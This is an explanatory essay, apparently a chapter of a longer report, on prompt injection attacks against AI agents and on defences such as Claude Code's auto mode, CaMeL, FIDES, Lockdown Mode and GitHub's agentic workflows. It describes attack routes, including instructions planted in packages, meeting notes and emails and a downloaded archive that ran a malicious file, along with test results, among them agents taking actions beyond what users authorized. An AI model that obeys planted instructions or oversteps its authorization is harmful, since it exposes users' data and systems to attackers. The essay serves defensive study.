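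The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful with their employer's live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. A planted instruction can lead to a command that looks routine, which people and classifiers would find harder to judge. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of these at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

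Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. In October, it announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps.

### What 720 failed injections can establish

Anthropic also commissioned an injection test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in Codex with a comparable automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

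Even without auto mode or any other permission checks, an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded. The published percentages are consistent with 720 attempts per model, which would mean about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A drop from two to zero with auto mode could easily be chance, so the test is good evidence that these models resist such attacks but weak evidence that auto mode helps. The difference was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded without its reviewer.

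As in the GitInject tests, zero successes don't imply a rate of zero. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that all 720 fail is then (1 − p)⁷²⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.42 percent, which is the usual 95 percent upper bound. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

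1 − (1 − 0.0042)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent.

The true rate may be far lower. At 0.01 percent, the same 1,000 attempts would have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success. The test can't distinguish between these two rates.

The test can't rule out higher success rates, because the attempts were not independent. Each scenario was run ten times with the same planted text and task, so if the first attempt fails, the others probably will too. If repeating a scenario added no information, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the upper bound would rise to about 4.1 percent. The right upper bound for these scenarios is somewhere between that and the figure that treats every attempt as independent.

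Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 18.3 percent of single tries. With ten tries, it succeeded at least once in 45 percent of cases. That figure would have been 87 percent if tries were independent and equally likely to succeed in every case, but successes clustered in the cases where the model was weak.

Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem for the calculation, because it assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had revised them in response to failures against the newer models or auto mode. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 15,000 tries by the weakest attacker, which gives an upper bound of 0.02 percent by the same formula. The strongest attacker then broke 13 scenarios in fewer tries, a success rate more than four times that bound.

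### Outside tests of auto mode

Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve commands all day, but notes that it still let through 11 percent of dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He worries most about an attack in which a software package tells the agent to run a helper program before testing the code, and the helper steals data. The instruction looks like part of the job, as in the setup notes that 0DIN used against Claude Code, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. In 2025 he wrote that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent.

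Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported a similar attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026) describes the attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The agent downloaded an archive during its work and ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. Rehberger put the success rate at 80 percent. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

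This doesn't directly contradict the Trajectory Labs result. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, since Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. The distinction makes little difference to a developer whose machine runs the malicious file. Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* cautions that the rate comes from a small, unconfirmed sample.

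BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports another outside test, of an earlier auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81 percent) that went beyond what the user had authorized, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. The test used vague or overly broad user requests and no attacker, so it measures a different weakness from prompt injection. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Trajectory Labs evaluation.

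### Attacks on real victims

Planted instructions already appear outside laboratories, some with modest aims. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who put instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000. It also cites a Google study that found malicious injections on the web rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

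Both figures count planted text. They don't measure whether an assistant obeyed it or whether the people who wrote it used ready-made criminal tools. The ClawHavoc campaign against OpenClaw users is evidence that criminals are interested in agents, but not that they use injections.

Researchers have demonstrated roughly thirty injection attacks on commercial assistants and agents since 2024. Most known victims were affected by the unauthorized Cline release or the Instagram takeovers, and neither is a proven case of prompt injection. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection.

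This ratio can't be used to estimate risk, because researchers publish their successes to earn bounties and reputations, while thieves have good reason to keep quiet. What we can infer from the shortage of known victims depends on how likely a successful attack is to become public. If each one had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would fall below 5 percent after about 30 attacks. If each had a 1 percent chance, that would take about 300 attacks. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely differs between kinds of attack.

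Attacks that change something visible are hard to hide for long, though Meta took about six weeks to discover the Instagram takeovers. The lack of reports of similar attacks is reasonable evidence that attackers are not yet using injections for large-scale sabotage or open theft.

A lack of customer reports is much weaker evidence when data is copied quietly. In the EchoLeak and Slack AI demonstrations, the assistant's answer didn't refer to the attacker's message, so a real victim would have had little to report. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is stronger evidence because the company runs the servers, but outsiders can't check which records it searched or how far back they go.

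## Redesigning these deployments

No current model resists every planted instruction, but the company that deploys an assistant decides which data and actions the model can access. Four changes to the surrounding software limit the damage from a planted instruction without relying on the model to resist it.

### Four changes and the paths they close

The simplest change is to give the assistant access only to data that the current requester may see. The shop's customer-bound token did this, which prevented leaks of other customers' records. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend the same for a booking assistant and expect no loss of usefulness. This restriction helps less when the requester may see almost everything. The owner in the Pacman demonstration was allowed to read his private repositories,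 so an assistant like his needs a narrower limit based on the task.

A developer can also keep the outsider's text away from the model that acts by having another model, with no tools, read it and pass on only a value from a fixed list. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports without opening them. The agent calls a small program that starts a fresh model with no project files or network access. That model reads the report and returns one of three words. A planted instruction can hijack it, but it has nothing to misuse, and the software discards it afterwards.

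Whoever wrote the report can then influence the agent only by changing which of the three words it receives. One word out of three carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. This limit holds only if the reader's timing and errors carry no extra information and the agent does not open the report itself.

Restricting outputs to fixed destinations, without arbitrary links or images, closes the leak paths that researchers used in ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and the attack on Slack AI. The attacker must also be unable to read those destinations, unlike the support ticket in the Supabase demonstration. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar gap in sandboxes that permit email, where planted text can still make the agent put private data in a plausible message.

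The most disruptive change is to withdraw privileges once untrusted text has entered the session. The one-way switch in Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a simple version. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant could still answer its user, but it could no longer send mail or change records. This prevents tampering whatever the email contains, and it also prevents leaks if the on-screen answer can't load images. The change is disruptive because people often want an assistant to read something and then act on it.

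### Patterns that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they propose six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results. A shop's bot might fetch a link to a customer's last order or send the customer to the page for changing a password. Text planted in the order record can't affect the bot, because the bot never reads the record. But the bot can't help with requests the developers didn't foresee.

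*Plan-then-execute* lets the agent handle untrusted data but fixes its tool calls beforehand. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, the model commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, though it can change the email's contents. *Code-then-execute* works the same way, except that the model writes a short program instead of a list of calls.

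With *map-reduce*, a separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes, no or a number. Ordinary code can then combine the answers. If a recruiter used this design, the job applicant who hid a line in his CV could still raise his own score, but he couldn't affect anyone else's.

Map-reduce is a special case of the *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. Ordinary software fills in the contents when it runs the call.

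*Context minimization* deals with users who attack the bot themselves. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's bot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount. The software turns his message into a database query, deletes the message, and has the model write its reply from the result alone.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess the patterns by reasoning through ten case studies. They expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because the contents of an email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. Even so, a quarantined model that drafts a reply to an attacker could hide private data in the draft using invisible characters.

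A coding agent loses much more. In the paper's safest design, it sees outside code only as a formal description of the available functions, with a limit on the length of each name. It therefore works without the explanations and examples that a programmer would read.

### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a gap in the dual LLM pattern. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says his email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. The quarantined model then looks up the address, but a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model passes this address on without seeing it, and the attacker gets the document.

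CaMeL, the team's system, fills this gap by tracking the origin of every value. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model sees only the user's request, which it turns into a program in a restricted version of Python. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program and tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, these tags record where a value came from and who may read it.

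A value inherits the history of the data it came from. If the meeting notes are untrusted, so is any address the quarantined model finds in them. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For Bob's document, the policy might allow known contacts as recipients and ask the user about anyone else.

Mara's question about which messages need a reply would become a program that fetches her unread mail, has the quarantined model judge each message and lists the ones that need a reply. The program never searches for bank details or sends email, so the supposed plumber can't make it do either. He can still get his own message onto the list. If the quarantined model reads all the messages together, he may also be able to keep others off it.

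The DeepMind team acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approving actions the policies don't settle. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. But he was nervous about any design that makes users think about security policies, because he finds that hard himself after two decades in the field.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit of CaMeL, that its plan can't depend on what the tools return. For example, a user can't ask CaMeL to carry out the tasks listed in an email, because the choice of tools would depend on text that the planning model never sees.

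### How well CaMeL has done in tests

The DeepMind team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks while reading planted instructions. Other teams have since measured CaMeL's security and cost.

*CapLite* (2026) compared defences on 15 small models and found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, or 0.14 percent. CapLite, the paper's own system, let through none. Both completed about 29 percent of the users' tasks under attack, but CaMeL used 5.5 times as many tokens as CapLite. Three less strict defences completed 35 to 41 percent but let through 214 to 676 attacks. Completion rates were low throughout, perhaps partly because small models struggle with such tasks anyway.

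A test on a more recent model was less favourable to CaMeL. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that the selected AgentDojo attacks all failed even against the undefended model, so the researchers generated new ones. CaMeL lowered the success rate of the new attacks from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. With one of the filters tested, 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks.

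Many companies would choose the filter on those figures, but the figures may come from only 40 cases, since the published rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent. The gap in security would then be the difference between one successful attack and three. The attacks were also written in advance, and attackers who adapt have broken many filters that did well in such tests. Rewording an email, however, doesn't change the source that CaMeL's interpreter records for an address.

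### FIDES lets the agent look, at a price

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which can handle some tasks that CaMeL's fixed plans exclude. FIDES labels every value as trusted or untrusted and attaches a list of the people who may read it. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Only people who may read every source may read the result, as in the audience rule for meeting summaries.

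FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, so the planning model doesn't see them. The model can pass a variable to a tool unopened, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it with a yes, a no or a choice from a list. It can also open the variable, but this marks the whole session as untrusted. The software then blocks consequential actions, though it may still allow the agent to send data to people who are already entitled to read it.

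For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model first reports whether there is a request. If there is, it copies the date, time and names into a form, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The yes-or-no answer is also untrusted, but Costa and colleagues relax the rule for it because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. An outsider can still use an email to put a false meeting in the calendar, because the agent is allowed to add meetings.

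Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies enabled. This count excludes some attacks that the benchmark scored as successes, including messages that the policies permitted and changes to text that didn't affect the agent's plan or leak anything. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policies, but an attack could still falsify a summary without violating them.

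The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on the content of the fetched data.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks that depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
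| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. An ordinary agent with no policies completes 84 percent of tasks on average over the four settings, while FIDES completes 50 percent. FIDES has no advantage under the same policies in the travel setting, where the policies allow many tools even in an untrusted session. The ordinary agent therefore loses nothing there, while FIDES does worse because GPT-4o has difficulty handling variables. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES's average advantage under the same policies grew to 16 points.

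Running costs vary widely as well. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL and FIDES on 17 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. The additional model calls cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. The agents' output rose from about 13,000 tokens without a defence to 456,000 with CaMeL and 1.9 million with FIDES. The defended agents had up to five tries at each task, which may account for part of the increase.

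Newer systems track the influence of untrusted data in more detail. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) mentions NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether such data has influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. More precise tracking could keep a system from blocking an action just because unrelated untrusted text is in the session.

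### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a much blunter restriction on outputs as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI first intended it for people such as executives and security teams, and wrote that most users don't need it.

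According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT in this mode browses only stored copies of web pages. It may not display images in its answers, and it can't download files. Agent mode and deep research, a feature for longer investigations, are turned off. An attack like EchoLeak would have no image to load, and Ayush Paul's trail of links would produce no visits for the site's owner to see.

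The setting doesn't affect memory, file uploads, shared conversations or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also says that text planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still lead ChatGPT to a wrong answer. The company expects the setting to substantially reduce the risk of leaks but gives no measurement or guarantee.

Connected apps are the largest remaining risk. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access and changes through apps when they conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. The Supabase ticket and the calendar event in the Miggo attack would both fail that test, although companies would normally trust a database or calendar app.

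### Safeguards in GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the feature that Noma attacked in GitLost, limits the agent's authority but still lets it read issues. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists four principles: use several layers of defence, don't trust agents with secrets, stage and check all writes, and log everything. By default, GitHub runs the agent in a sandbox with read-only tools, no secrets and a list of permitted network addresses. A separate proxy holds the credential for the model, so the agent doesn't have the kind of key that Aonan Guan extracted from three other products.

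The agent can't post a comment or open a pull request itself. It saves a proposal, and a separate job with narrow permissions carries it out if the team has declared that kind of output in the workflow. Before the job does this, an automatic check looks for injections, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that workflows started by pull requests ignore those from forks unless the team allows them.

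InfoQ (2026) describes the resulting changes as reviewable and subject to approval. In GitLost, though, nobody approved the comment, and the agent's permissions allowed every step of the leak. A scan for secrets looks for things like passwords, so it would not stop a README just because it was private. To stop the leak, the job that posts comments would have had to compare who could read the comment with who could read each repository the agent had opened.

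### Three redesigns

The table applies the four changes to the shop's refund bot, an agent that sorts new issues, and the meeting summarizer at Hanne's company. The issue agent's initial setup resembles Cline's workflow.

| Deployment | Inputs | Authority | Outputs | Function lost | Attack remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support bot, before | Customer's message, full record, old tickets | Token for all 50,000 customers | Free text with links and images; refunds to any card | – | Copying other customers' records; diverting refunds |
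| Support bot, after | Customer's message and own orders | Token for the logged-in customer | Fixed actions and reply templates; automatic refunds up to £20 | Help with unusual requests; instant larger refunds | A false claim for £20 |
| Issue triage, before | Issue text inside the agent's instructions | Shell, model key, cache shared with releases | Comments, labels, commands | – | Stealing keys; tampering with a release |
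| Issue triage, after | Issue text, seen only by a model without tools | A script that can only set labels | One label from a fixed list | Replies to reporters; investigation of bugs | A wrong label |
| Meeting summarizer, before | Transcript, meeting chat, invitation, company channels | Token for 40 channels | Recap with links, sent to everyone on the call | – | Leaking the price limit; false commitments |
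| Meeting summarizer, after | Transcript of this call | Access to this call only | Plain text, sent only to people entitled to the transcript | Background research; links; automatic tasks | A false or slanted summary |

Owen can no longer read anyone else's record, but a false claim can still earn him £20.

In the triage design, a separate run of the model reads each issue, so an outsider can mislabel only his own report. This is mostly a nuisance, unless the label triggers another workflow. For example, if a project automatically sends every issue labelled "bug" to a coding agent, an outsider who gets the model to choose that label can start the agent. The fixed list should therefore contain only labels that trigger no other workflow.

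The summarizer still has the most serious weakness, because a useful summary can't be reduced to a choice from a list. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a planted email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Similarly, Felix's invented discount could still end up in the notes. The software could label each commitment with the speaker's name and the time, so colleagues could check it against the recording.

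*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) distinguishes between preventing forbidden actions and preventing harm. Software outside the model can reliably stop an agent from doing what its policy prohibits, but someone can still cause harm through an action the policy permits, such as the £20 refund or the entry in the notes.

### Whether separation removes what makes agents useful

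Software engineering provides the strongest case against strict separation. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that agents with fixed plans are poorly suited to long programming tasks, which require running the code, looking at what went wrong and changing approach. If a quarantined model passes on only a restricted version of what it reads, it is hard to include enough information. The agent then performs worse, or developers have to design a procedure for each kind of task. In the triage design, for example, Ines's agent can learn almost nothing from the label "bug" about how to fix the fault.

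*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the defences it surveyed can't support tasks where the right action depends on the fetched content. It also found that 33 of 41 defences need extra computation.

How much this matters depends on the work. Only 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on the data in this way, compared with over 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. The low office figure agrees with Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' expectation that an email assistant would lose little. However, researchers wrote these tasks for a benchmark, and real users may more often ask an assistant to do whatever an email requests.

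Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. They report that such systems complete up to 30 percent fewer tasks than an undefended agent, but they note that the undefended agent in these tests acts without asking anyone. Many real agents ask a person before each consequential action. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that did this completed only 24.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks without needing an approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 59.1 percent for PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the policies and can choose steps that comply with them.

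PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a text instead of each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but the approval also covers any task hidden in the email. The PRUDENTIA team assumed in its tests that people would stop any harmful action they were asked about, but few of Anthropic's testers did so. The team's comparison is also less relevant to products such as Claude Code, where a classifier has replaced most approvals.

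*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. FIDES improved with o1, which supports this expectation for tasks whose steps a model can work out in advance. Better planning won't help with a bug whose cause appears only in the stranger's report.

For that kind of work, a company can let the agent read any untrusted input but limit its access to private data and external actions. Ines could run her agent on a temporary machine with a copy of her public library, no keys, and no way to send anything out except a proposed change. The agent could read the whole bug report and run the program as often as it needed. A planted instruction could still make it write a subtle flaw into the fix, and Ines would have to find that flaw in review before she published the next version.
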